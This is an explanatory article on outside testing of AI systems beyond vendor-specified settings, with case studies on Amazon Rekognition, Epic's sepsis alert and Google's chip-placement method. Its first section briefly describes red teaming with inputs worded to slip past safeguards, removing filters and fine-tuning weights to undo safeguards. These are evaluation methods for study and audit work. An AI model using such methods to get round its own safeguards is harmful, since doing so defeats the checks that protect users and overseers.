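# Independent testing and modification of AI systems beyond the use their developers specify

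## What it means to test an AI system outside its specified use

Companies that build AI systems usually tell customers what to use them for, on what material, and at which settings. Outside researchers and auditors often run them differently to find out what happens when conditions change or when someone ignores the instructions. Suppose a firm sells a program that flags welds that may have cracked in photographs of steel bridges. The program scores each weld from 0 to 100, and the firm tells inspectors in its manual to look again at any weld that scores above 40. A university engineer raises that threshold to 80, runs the program on 500 welds whose condition she knows, and finds that it now misses a third of the cracks. The firm replies that nobody should run the program at 80.

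Both of them may be right. Whether the engineer has found a fault depends on facts neither has mentioned, such as where working inspectors set the threshold. The separate question of whether she should have run the experiment at all may depend on her licence.

### Model, system and configuration

Arguments about testing need a narrower meaning of "model" than the one common in marketing, where the word often covers everything the company sells. A model is the trained network, defined by its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A system is a model together with the instructions, tools, filters and interface through which people use it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a review of 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, makes nearly the same distinction. It defines a model as the trained parameters plus the architecture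 needed to run them.

By that test, a fine-tuning adapter, a small set of extra trained weights attached to a finished network, is part of the model. The model does not include the system prompt (standing instructions it receives along with the user's words), the temperature setting (which controls how random each word choice is), or a database in which the system looks things up. Filters are harder to classify because many are themselves small trained networks, but Sun and colleagues treat them as parts of the system.

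The distinction between a model and the system built around it can affect who is held responsible for harmful output. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because components of the application had elicited the material. Companies' own documents draw the distinction less clearly. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" for GPT-4, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also describes safety filters outside the model.

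A configuration is the set of settings under which a system runs. For a system built on a language model it includes at least:

- the version of the model
- the system prompt and other standing instructions
- the temperature, and any threshold for acting on a score
- the tools the model can call and the filters in force
- the computing budget, meaning how long the system may work and how many attempts it gets

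A model may give different results if its version, temperature or prompts change. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the AAIMES Network, an international group of government testing bodies, therefore asks evaluators to report which ones they used.

Specified use is the configuration and purpose that the developer states for the system. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act uses a similar term, "intended purpose", which it bases on promotional material, sales statements and technical documentation as well as the manual. If the bridge firm's brochure had shown the program running at 80, the firm could not easily claim that this setting was outside the intended purpose.

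### Five departures, from mildest to strongest

The mildest departure from specified use is to give an unmodified system unusual inputs, such as photographs taken in fog, a question in a rare dialect, or a request worded to slip past a safeguard. Red teaming means acting as an adversary would to find harmful or unintended behaviour. Tests of this kind expose failures that any user could encounter without changing a setting, but they cannot establish how badly the system can behave. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that the worst behaviour an evaluator finds by trying inputs is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do, because nobody can try every input. Language models read text as tokens, which are fragments of words from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. A vocabulary of that size allows 100,000²⁰,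 or 10¹⁰⁰, different strings of just twenty tokens, while the observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ particles.

Changing a setting, as the engineer did, shows how much a result depends on a choice the customer can make. If she had kept the threshold at 40 and varied only the photographs, she would have learned the error rate only at 40. By moving the threshold in steps, she can measure how many cracks the program misses and how many sound welds it flags at each value. She can also see whether the recommended setting is safe or whether performance collapses at nearby values.

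Replacing the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts, can reveal abilities that no setting on the vendor's product would bring out. A model that fails a programming task in a chat window may finish it once it can run its code, read the error message and try again. Evaluators use the word "elicitation" for adjusting prompts, tools or training to draw out a model's best performance. In the scheme set out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a company that significantly extends another firm's model with features such as tool use counts as a developer.

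Safeguards can interfere with all these tests. When a system declines a question about pathogens, the tester cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a safeguard is blocking the answer. Removing the filters helps to distinguish the two. Because developers also train models to refuse, evaluators sometimes ask for a helpful-only model, one not trained to refuse harmful requests. Brundage and colleagues list access to such models separately from access to the production version, because the first is used to measure what the model can do and the second to measure how the product behaves in the world. Outsiders usually need the developer's help to test a closed product without filters.

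The strongest departure from specified use is changing the model's weights, typically by fine-tuning, which is further training. This can show whether a dangerous ability has been removed or only suppressed, and whether safeguards survive deliberate attempts to undo them. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model, so any user could make such an attempt. The argument for these tests is less direct when a model stays on the developer's computers. Che and colleagues appeal to safety engineering, where designers make buildings to bear several times the expected load. They also found that tests that altered a model's internals gave a conservative estimate of how well unfamiliar attacks through inputs would succeed. Their experiments used variants of one fairly small model, Llama 3 8B, so it is uncertain how far the finding applies to the largest models.

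These tests are ordered by how deeply the tester intervenes in the system, which is a poor guide to how realistic each test is. Some inputs that fool a system will never occur outside a laboratory, while people routinely fine-tune open-weight models.

### Validity and permission

People who argue over such tests are often arguing about two questions at once. One is validity, meaning whether the result describes the system people use or its worst case. If half of all bridge inspectors turn the threshold up to 80 to save time, the engineer's test at that setting measures ordinary use. If hardly anyone does but the control allows it, the test measures something about the worst case. If the shipped product locks the threshold at 40, her figure may describe a system that no one will ever run. The AAIMES Network therefore asks evaluators to state whether a test represents a typical user, an expert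 or a malicious user.

One missed crack, properly recorded, proves that the program can miss cracks in that configuration, but a run with no misses proves much less. In the AAIMES Network's example, a system that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so if a tester changes a setting and the score falls from 87 to 83, the drop may be due to chance.

Test results for a model may not hold for the systems built on it. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a survey in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI assessed the model and only 3% assessed the full system. Testing the model alone misses faults that arise between components, such as a warning that never reaches the operator.

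Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, which favours the bridge firm. But Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to evaluate the risks under "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well. If the program counted as high-risk and the firm could have foreseen that inspectors would run it at 80, "nobody should run it at 80" would not be a sufficient answer about risk. These duties are not yet in force for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, by the law firm DLA Piper, gives their start date as December 2, 2027.

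The other question is who may run the test and who decides. Testers need little permission from the developer of an open-weight model once the weights are public, though a licence may still set conditions. If the model is closed, the developer controls the accounts, the terms of service and any deeper access. Some researchers want a safe harbor, a promise or rule that protects good-faith testers from legal action or loss of access.

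Evaluators may also be allowed to take part in a test but have little control over it. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish authority over a test's design from authority over the computers, data, funding and model access it runs on. In a 2025 international exercise on AI agents, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model. Across twelve African evaluation projects, evaluators who designed the tests but didn't control the infrastructure had partial independence at most.

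A test can be correct even if it breaches a contract, and a fully authorized test may teach little, which is the concern of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). But how a developer handles permission can make a test less valid. If the developer withholds the configuration that customers run, outside testers have to guess at it, and the developer can then object that they guessed wrong.

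### Who tests, and what they can see

First-party testing is testing by the developer. In quality assurance, second-party testing is a customer's check on a supplier, though some writers on AI use the term for contractors the developer hires. Third-party testing is testing by a person or body that neither built the system nor belongs to the organisation that did. This definition doesn't cover who pays the tester, which also matters. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them, from self-review up to an auditor appointed and paid by someone other than the audited company, with enforceable rights of access. Most third-party audits of algorithms fall short of the top grade because the audited company pays for them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed arrangement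 could protect AI companies more than people.

An evaluator tests what a model or system does, while an auditor checks a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard. The engineer who counts missed cracks is an evaluator. An auditor might go through the bridge firm's records to see whether it tested the program as its safety policy requires. Many authors use "audit" for both kinds of work. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 documents on audits that look beyond the model and found that nearly two-thirds proposed or conceptualised an approach rather than applying an existing one.

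Reproduction means getting the same result again with the original method, code and data. Replication means testing the same claim again with new data or an independent implementation. Some older computer science writing swaps the two terms. A second engineer would reproduce the first one's result by rerunning her files, and replicate it by photographing another 500 welds. A failed reproduction suggests an error or a missing detail in the original work. A failed replication is harder to interpret, because the claim may be false or may hold only in a configuration that the second team did not match.

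Black-box access lets a tester only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access also opens up the model's weights and internal activity. Grey-box access falls between the two and might include the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. Testing unusual inputs and many new scaffolds requires only black-box access, but changing the weights requires either the weights themselves or a fine-tuning service. Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that white-box access allows stronger attacks and closer interpretation. They also describe "outside-the-box" access to such things as code, documentation and the developer's internal findings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit because the results are faithful to how the system would behave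 in practice. That holds only if the tester has access to the same configuration that customers get.

### Independent testing and developer control

Independent testing is useful because a company that wants to release a product has an incentive to judge it safe, and its staff may share the same blind spots. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States, testing models before release, found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Outsiders bring other expertise, and customers and insurers have more reason to believe them. They can also test uses that the manual forbids but that careless users and attackers will try. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that checking only the final version misses dangers that arise while a company is still using a model internally. The AI Evaluator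 Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, therefore asks all frontier AI companies to embed outside evaluators who keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

The general case for developer control rests on knowledge, security and responsibility for the product. Developers see more of the system than outsiders do and know how customers run it, so they can spot a test that misrepresents it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI with support from Google, lists theft of the model, accidental exposure and stolen credentials among the dangers of deep access. Publication can also do harm, since a full account of how a tester got past the safeguards shows attackers how to do the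 same. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, out of concern that findings could reveal trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both the state of the evaluators' science and their independence. Even Brundage and colleagues, who want far more outside auditing, would give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors.

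## Face recognition and sepsis alerts tested at settings the vendors disowned

Software that scores each case and acts when the score is high enough can have three thresholds: the one the vendor recommends for a given purpose, the default, and the one customers actually use. When all three are the same, a tester can easily justify using it. The vendors disputed two well-known tests of commercial products, one of a face recognition service and one of a hospital warning system for sepsis, saying the testers had used the wrong threshold.

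### The ACLU's test of Amazon Rekognition

Rekognition is an image-analysis service sold by Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). A customer can upload a collection of photographs, submit a new one, and get back the faces in the collection that most resemble it. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which wanted a moratorium on police use of such tools, ran a test that cost $12.33. It built a collection from 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs and searched it for all 535 members of Congress, using Amazon's default match settings. The service returned false matches for 28 of them, according to the ACLU's *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*.

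Of the 28 false matches, 11 (nearly 40%) were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. A proportionate share would have been five or six. If each false match had an independent one-in-five chance of falling on a member of colour, 11 or more would occur about 1.5% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The software may not be the only cause. If the arrest photographs showed a high share of people of colour, members of colour would have had more lookalikes in the collection. Police also search arrest photographs, so they would have the same problem.

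Amazon objected to the threshold, which was the default of 80%. A spokesperson said that 80% was acceptable for photos of hot dogs, chairs and animals but not for identifying people, and that Amazon guided customers to use at least 95% for law enforcement, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). Matt Wood, the AWS manager in charge of deep learning, described 80% as a good default for general use but recommended 99% for police work in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018).

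Amazon also ran its own version of the test, searching for the members of Congress in a collection of 850,000 faces at a 99% threshold. It got no false matches, according to a passage from Wood's post that the CCTV User Group reproduces.

### What the threshold does

Rekognition finds the face in each image, crops and straightens it, and converts it into a list of numbers, which AWS calls a face vector. It compares two vectors and gives the pair a similarity score from 0 to 100. The customer, not the service, decides whether two photographs show the same person, usually by accepting every pair that scores above a threshold. AWS's *Rekognition face matching*, a guide to the service dated October 2024, describes these steps and two kinds of error, false matches between different people and missed matches between images of the same person, called false non-matches.

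Two photos of the same person tend to score higher than photos of two strangers, but the ranges overlap. Two strangers may have similar faces and be photographed in similar lighting, while one man may look different after ageing ten years and growing a beard. Raising the threshold therefore rejects some false matches but also some true ones. A similarity score of 80% does not mean an 80% chance that the two faces belong to the same person, and in the ACLU's test every match was wrong.

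The ACLU's figures give a rough error rate at the default. Searching for 535 people among 25,000 photographs takes

535 × 25,000 = 13,375,000 comparisons,

and 28 false matches among them make a rate of

28 ÷ 13,375,000 ≈ 0.0000021,

or about two per million comparisons. (If the service returned two wrong faces for any member, the rate was slightly higher.) That sounds negligible, but one search of a police database involves a great many comparisons. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, uploaded 300,000 mugshots when it first tried the service, according to Biometric Update's *Washington County Sheriff’s Office using Amazon facial recognition to ID suspects*. At the ACLU's rate, a search of that many photographs would bring up 0.63 false matches on average. The table extends the sum to other sizes.

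| Photographs in the collection | False matches per search, on average | Chance of at least one | False matches for 535 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 0.05 | 5% | 28 |
| 300,000 | 0.63 | 47% | 336 |
| 850,000 | 1.78 | 83% | 952 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.09 | 88% | 1,120 |

The averages hold as long as the rate stays the same in the bigger collection. The chances in the third column also assume that the comparisons are independent, which is not quite true. Some people have common-looking faces and draw several false matches, while others draw none, so the real share of searches with at least one error is probably lower than the table shows. A police collection may also hold several photographs of one person, and someone who resembles him will match them all.

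The 28 errors amount to two in a million comparisons, 5% of the people searched for, or 100% of the matches returned, depending on the denominator. Comparitech, a consumer technology site, gives a similar example from Britain. London's Metropolitan Police claimed one mistake in 1,000 by dividing wrong matches by everyone whose face the cameras had scanned, while University of Essex researchers used a different denominator and calculated an error rate of 81%.

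An officer looking at a match mostly needs to know how often matches are wrong. If half the people the sheriff's office searches for were in its collection of 300,000, and the service always found them, a hundred searches would produce 50 correct matches and about 63 false ones. In the ACLU's test, 100% of matches were false because there were no correct matches to find, so that figure doesn't measure how often matches are wrong in police work.

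Amazon's rerun shows that the threshold matters. Searching 850,000 faces for 535 people takes about 455 million comparisons. At the ACLU's rate, about 950 of those would have been false matches, but Amazon got none. However, Amazon changed the face collection as well as the threshold, so the two tests do not isolate the threshold's effect. Comparitech later repeated the test at an 80% threshold and got an average of 32 false matches among members of Congress, close to the ACLU's 28.

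When a test produces no false matches, as Amazon's did, a standard rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate, with 95% confidence, at three divided by the number of trials. If each comparison counts as a trial, that is under seven false matches per billion comparisons. But Amazon searched for only 535 different people, and if each person counts as a trial, about one person in 180 could still draw a false match.

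Later figures suggest that the spokesperson's 95% threshold would still have produced false matches in a large collection. iBeta, an accredited testing laboratory, tested Rekognition at that threshold on sharp, well-lit identity photographs. AWS reports that in the worst of six demographic groups, the service correctly distinguished 99.99988% of pairs of different people, which is equivalent to 1.2 false matches per million comparisons, or 0.36 per search of 300,000 photographs. This rate is hard to compare with the ACLU's, which is an average over everyone and comes from an older version of the service. In the worst group, Rekognition also missed fewer than three in 10,000 pairs of photographs of the same person, but shop security cameras seldom produce images as good as passport photographs.

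A high threshold can exclude correct matches. A slide in a presentation by the Washington County sheriff's office, which the ACLU obtained through a records request and Gizmodo described, shows a correct identification with a score of 96.03%. A 99% threshold would have missed that person. Tests like the ACLU's and Amazon's don't measure such misses because they count only false matches, so a threshold that returned no matches would score best.

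### Which settings police used

Amazon's defence assumed that police used a confidence threshold of 95% or 99%. In early 2019 a spokesman for the Washington County Sheriff's Office, the only police customer Amazon had acknowledged, told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold." The system returned the five most similar faces, however low their scores. Deputies did not see the scores, Business Insider reported, citing a *Washington Post* investigation. More than 150 officers ran over 1,000 searches in a year, according to the *Post*'s count, cited in Biometric Update's *Oregon police using Amazon facial biometrics with suspect sketches and dead bodies*. Police credited the system with dozens of arrests.

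The ACLU's 80% setting was stricter than the sheriff's. If deputies searched for someone who was not in their collection, they would see five wrong faces every time.

Amazon had reason to know about this arrangement, because it had worked with the Washington County office on the design of the five-face display. *About-Face*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), traces the confidence thresholds Amazon recommended over ten months. Before the ACLU published its test, Amazon had run a blog post with a police client that showed a search for persons of interest at 85%. On the day of the test it recommended 95% and then 99%. After Gizmodo's article, Wood defended the office by saying that humans reviewed every lead, and an Amazon spokesperson said that police who ignored the 99% advice were not using the service irresponsibly. Within weeks Amazon published guidelines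 that again told police to use 99% for identification.

The sheriff's office answered the ACLU better than Amazon did. It told Gizmodo that it had never treated the results as matches, only as leads, and that its policy barred investigators from acting on a lead alone. This is a fair limit on the ACLU's finding, because the ACLU measured how often the software would show an officer an innocent person's face, and nobody measured how often the officer would then be misled. ACLU of Northern California said that the test mirrored the Oregon deployment. The test used the same service and the same kind of photographs, but it left out the human review and used a threshold more favorable to the software than the sheriff's practice.

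### The audit of gender classification

Rekognition also guesses attributes of a face, such as whether it is smiling or is a man's or a woman's. AWS calls this facial analysis and distinguishes it from facial recognition, which the ACLU tested. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of how well three companies' products classified gender. They used photographs of parliamentarians, 45% of them women and 46% with darker skin. Earlier test sets had consisted mostly of light-skinned men.

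*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) examined the effect of the publicity. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, a smaller face-analysis company. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the companies in the original audit, had all released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's error rate was 8.66% overall, 31.37% for darker-skinned women and zero for lighter-skinned men.

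Wood again answered for the company, in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, and objected to how the researchers had configured their test. He wrote that they had tested facial analysis, which uses different technology and training data from facial recognition, so their results could show nothing about how accurately Rekognition matches faces. He added that they had used a version from before a significant update in November and had not stated their confidence threshold, and that Amazon could not reproduce their results. In its own test on more than 12,000 images, evenly split by sex and across six ethnic groups, Amazon found no significant difference in the accuracy of gender classification between the groups.

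The audit's result stands for gender classification, a product that Amazon sold. The complaint about the wrong function is correct in that an error rate for guessing gender is not an error rate for matching faces. Anyone who quoted 31% as the chance of a wrongful police match was mistaken. Buolamwini replied that a company with one biased face product had reason to doubt its others. Later in 2019, a study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology supported her point across the industry, finding demographic differences in face matching too. Amazon's reply had a similar flaw, because it cited a test of face matching to rebut a finding about gender classification. In that test, a search for parliamentarians among a million other faces produced no false matches at 99%.

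The dates support the researchers against the complaint that they tested an old version, because they tested in August what Amazon was selling in August. Amazon's November update may have fixed the fault, but customers had already used the service with it. The update also makes Amazon's failure to "reproduce" the result hard to interpret, because Amazon ran different photographs through a newer model, which is replication at best. An exact reproduction would have needed the August version, which only Amazon could supply, and the parliamentary photographs, which the researchers had not shared with any company at the time of the test. Amazon later accused the researchers of refusing to make their data and test parameters public. POGO calls this false, since the method had been public for about a year.

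The objection about confidence is stronger. *Note to Press* (2019), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, points out that Rekognition returns a confidence score with each guess about gender. In its documentation, Amazon advised a 99% threshold wherever a wrong classification could harm the person in the picture. If the service's mistakes about darker-skinned women mostly came with low scores, a careful customer would have discarded them. But that customer would also have had no answer for many darker-skinned women, so the service would still have worked better for lighter-skinned men. Settling how much the threshold would have helped would have required publishing each group's error rate and share of faces left unclassified at each setting.

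Outside researchers supported the audit in an open letter. Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition* reports that about 45 signed at first, including staff of Google, Facebook and Microsoft. The number had risen to 73 by the time POGO wrote. The signatories accused Amazon of misrepresenting the technical details and asked that such technology be tested "in ways that it is likely to be used".

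### What Amazon changed

Amazon did improve the function that it said the researchers had misjudged. *Saving Face* (2020), a study of the ethics of such audits, found that Amazon and Microsoft had both updated their products after the audits. Of the tasks it examined, both companies had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task on which the audits had publicly faulted them. This may mean that companies fix what a public test measures and leave related functions unchanged. If so, auditing a function with little bearing on police work may lead companies to fix that function and little else.

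In June 2020 Amazon stopped police from using Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations, at first for a year and then indefinitely. AWS's 2026 service terms still include the moratorium, with an exception for finding missing persons, but the wording covers only "police departments". When a Justice Department disclosure raised questions about the FBI's use of Rekognition, Amazon told Computer Weekly that nothing in the disclosure indicated a breach.

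If a law enforcement agency uses face comparison in an investigation, the terms require a trained person to examine the evidence independently before acting on it, and the agency must tell the public about its use. Amazon does not specify a threshold in the terms, but AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* still recommends 99% where accurate matches are important and suggests that 80% may be enough for personal photo collections. The default is still 80% when a programmer leaves out the optional threshold in a face search, according to AWS's *SearchFacesByImage*, the technical reference for the function.

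### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Early antibiotics save lives, so hospitals want a warning before the signs are obvious. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built a sepsis model into its software that recalculates a score for each patient every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the record. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had published much about how well it worked.

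In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model at the University of Michigan's hospital. They compared its scores with actual sepsis cases across 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%. They counted an alert whenever the score reached 6, which is within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

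At that threshold the model flagged about 6,970 stays, or 18% of the total. About 840 of these involved sepsis, so a doctor who answered every alert would have found sepsis in 12% of the patients. The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709. Doctors were also noticing most cases without help, and only 183 of the patients the model caught had not received timely antibiotics.

Epic replied that the researchers had used a hypothetical configuration and skipped the tuning that hospitals must do before turning the model on. It said that a threshold of 6 suited a rapid-response team that wanted to flag more patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would want a higher one.

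A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but caught fewer than a third of the cases, and a lower one would have caught more cases but set off even more alarms. How much this trade-off can be improved depends on how well the scores separate patients who will develop sepsis from those who won't. This is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Epic reported AUCs from 0.76 to 0.83, while Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

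AUC is calculated across all possible thresholds, so choosing a different one could not have raised it. Epic's reply therefore fails as a defence of the setting. "Tuning" can also mean retraining the model on a hospital's own patients, which may well improve the AUC, and the Michigan result does not rule that out. But Epic had published an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model it shipped, which hospitals could switch on without retraining.

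Part of the gap may arise because the model's inputs included doctors' orders, such as those for antibiotics. A patient whose doctor has just ordered antibiotics quite likely has an infection, so a score that rises at that moment looks accurate in test results but comes too late to be a useful warning. Kamran and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, tested this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. When they kept only the scores from before doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis, the model performed about as well as chance.

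Epic overhauled the model in 2022, the health news site STAT reported that October. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it on patients. These changes address the main criticisms and do much more than change the alert threshold. But if each hospital trains its own version, the product becomes harder to test from outside, because a good result in Michigan is weak evidence about a hospital in Texas.

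### When "you used it wrongly" is a good defence

Wood compared Rekognition to an oven, arguing that nobody should throw one out because a wrong temperature might burn the pizza. The comparison is fair to the technology but understates Amazon's responsibility. Rekognition's default confidence threshold was meant for other uses, and Amazon then helped a police customer install the system with no threshold.

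A test is hardest to dismiss when it uses the same settings as the customer. If the sheriff's deputies see five faces with no scores, they can't use accuracy measured at a 99% threshold to judge those matches. But the tester also has to reproduce the rest of the deputies' work, and Amazon could fairly object to anyone who treated a false match in the ACLU's test as equivalent to a false arrest. Amazon could also object that one sheriff's office doesn't represent all police, though this objection would have carried more weight if the company had been willing to name its other police customers or tell Gizmodo whether it tracked the thresholds they used.

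Default settings deserve a little less weight, because a sensible default for varied customers may be wrong for some of them. An 80% threshold suits most people sorting holiday photographs, who would rather see a few strangers than lose pictures of their children. The default counts against the product when the vendor sells it for riskier work and lets buyers start that work without choosing a threshold. Testing at the default is unfair when buyers doing that work routinely change it, or when the tester reports the result as the best the product can do.

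Advice in a manual is a good defence if the vendor gave it before the test, gave the same advice to everyone, and can show how the product performs when customers follow it, including what it misses. Amazon's advice was inconsistent, with settings of 85%, 95% and 99% in circulation within months, and its figure of zero false matches did not cover missed matches. The researchers who tested Epic's sepsis alert had followed the company's advice, so Epic had to argue that the advice was incomplete. A vendor who says that a product works only after local tuning concedes that its accuracy before tuning is unknown, and should not advertise an accuracy figure for the untuned product. The defence is also hard to check when the vendor has not published enough for outsiders to match its set-up, a recurring complaint in the dispute over Google's chip-design method.

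Testers can prevent much of this by reporting results at several settings, which often costs little. Rekognition returns a similarity score with every match, so the ACLU's $12.33 test had already produced scores for its 28 false matches. If the ACLU had published them, anyone could have counted how many of those matches would have remained at thresholds of 95% and 99%.

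## Google's chip-design method and the dispute over whether it was reproduced

Outsiders who wanted to check a chip-design method that Google researchers published in 2021 first had to rebuild parts of it. They reported that older methods did better, and the Google researchers replied that these critics had never run the method described in the paper. The people who tested Rekognition and Epic's sepsis model, by contrast, could run the product as customers did, and their dispute with each vendor was mostly about a setting.

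### How the method works

A chip consists of dozens of blocks. Each block may have millions of standard cells, which are tiny logic gates, and a few hundred macros, which are far larger components, mostly memories. A file called the netlist records which components the wires must connect. Macro placement means deciding where each macro goes. Poor placement lengthens the wires, which uses more power and delays signals, or crowds too many wires into one area, which is called congestion. Engineers measure delay as negative slack, the time by which a signal misses its deadline, and report both the worst case and the total for the block.

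Human designers can spend months on a chip layout, partly because commercial design software may need up to 72 hours to evaluate one version. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to place macros (*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, 2021). The network tries a layout, a program scores it, and training adjusts the network's weights to make choices that lead to high scores more likely. Each attempt has four steps.

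1. Clustering software groups the millions of standard cells into a few thousand clusters.
2. The network places the macros one at a time, largest first, on a grid that averages 30 rows and 30 columns. For each macro it gives every grid cell a probability, after ruling out cells that are too full.
3. Another program places the clusters by treating wires as springs that pull connected components together.
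4. A scoring function rates the finished layout, and the training algorithm updates the network.

The score is

−(wirelength + 0.01 × congestion + 0.01 × density),

and the network receives it only after placing the last macro. Wirelength here is an estimate. For each set of connected pins, the program draws the smallest rectangle that contains them and adds its width to its height, so pins at (0,0), (3,4) and (5,1) count as 5 + 4 = 9. Delay and power do not enter the score at all. Training needs tens of thousands of scored layouts, far too many for the commercial software, so the authors used this quick substitute, known as the proxy cost (the same sum without the minus sign, so lower is better).

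The network can learn from blocks it has already placed, while other placement software starts afresh on each one. The researchers pre-trained it for 48 hours on 20 blocks of the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's AI chip, and then fine-tuned it for up to six hours on each new block. A pre-trained network fine-tuned for 12 hours produced better layouts than one trained from scratch for 24.

Mirhoseini and colleagues claimed that in under six hours the method produced layouts that were "superior or comparable" to those of human designers on all key measures. Their main evidence came from tests on five TPU blocks. The method's layouts had a smaller worst delay than the human layouts on all five blocks and shorter wires on three, but a larger total delay on three. RePlAce, a leading academic program, finished in under an hour on one processor, but Mirhoseini and colleagues judged three of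 its five layouts unusable.

They also compared the method with simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s that makes random moves and swaps, keeps the improvements, and sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. Annealing's layouts had 14.4% more estimated wire and 24.1% more congestion. Annealing also used more computing, at 2,880 processor-hours per block against 1,920, if one graphics processor (GPU) counts as ten ordinary processors. But that comparison leaves out pre-training, which by the same count took

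20 workers × 20 processors × 48 hours = 19,200 processor-hours.

Spread over the five test blocks, this brings the method's total to 5,760 hours per block, twice that of annealing. If a company reused the network on hundreds of blocks, the added hours per block would be very small.

### What the San Diego team rebuilt

The authors offered their code "upon reasonable request", and in January 2022 Google began publishing a version called Circuit Training. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, evaluated it in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) and complained that missing data and code had hampered them. The training code and one test block, an open-source processor core called Ariane with 133 macros, were public, but the TPU blocks, the pre-trained weights and the code for the annealing comparison were not. Google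 supplied the scoring function and the program that places the clusters only in compiled form, which a computer can run but people cannot easily read. The team worked out what these two programs did, rewrote them, and wrote its own version of annealing.

The team tested three open processor designs, each in two manufacturing technologies, and a set of older IBM circuits. It compared Google's code with annealing, RePlAce, human designers and a commercial tool from Cadence, among others. Annealing and the commercial tool outperformed Google's code, which was also slow. In *Updates Spark Uproar*, a Communications of the ACM article, Igor Markov, a chip-design specialist and critic of Google's method, used the team's results to give run times of 32.31 hours for Google's code, 12.5 hours for annealing and three minutes for Cadence's tool. In the same article, Patrick Madden of Binghamton University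 used the team's results for 18 chips to show that Google's code used 35% more wire than RePlAce, while annealing used 17% more than RePlAce.

Google's researchers point out that their method beat RePlAce in the team's main table, where RePlAce produced no result for two of the six test cases. Which program does better therefore seems to depend on the chip.

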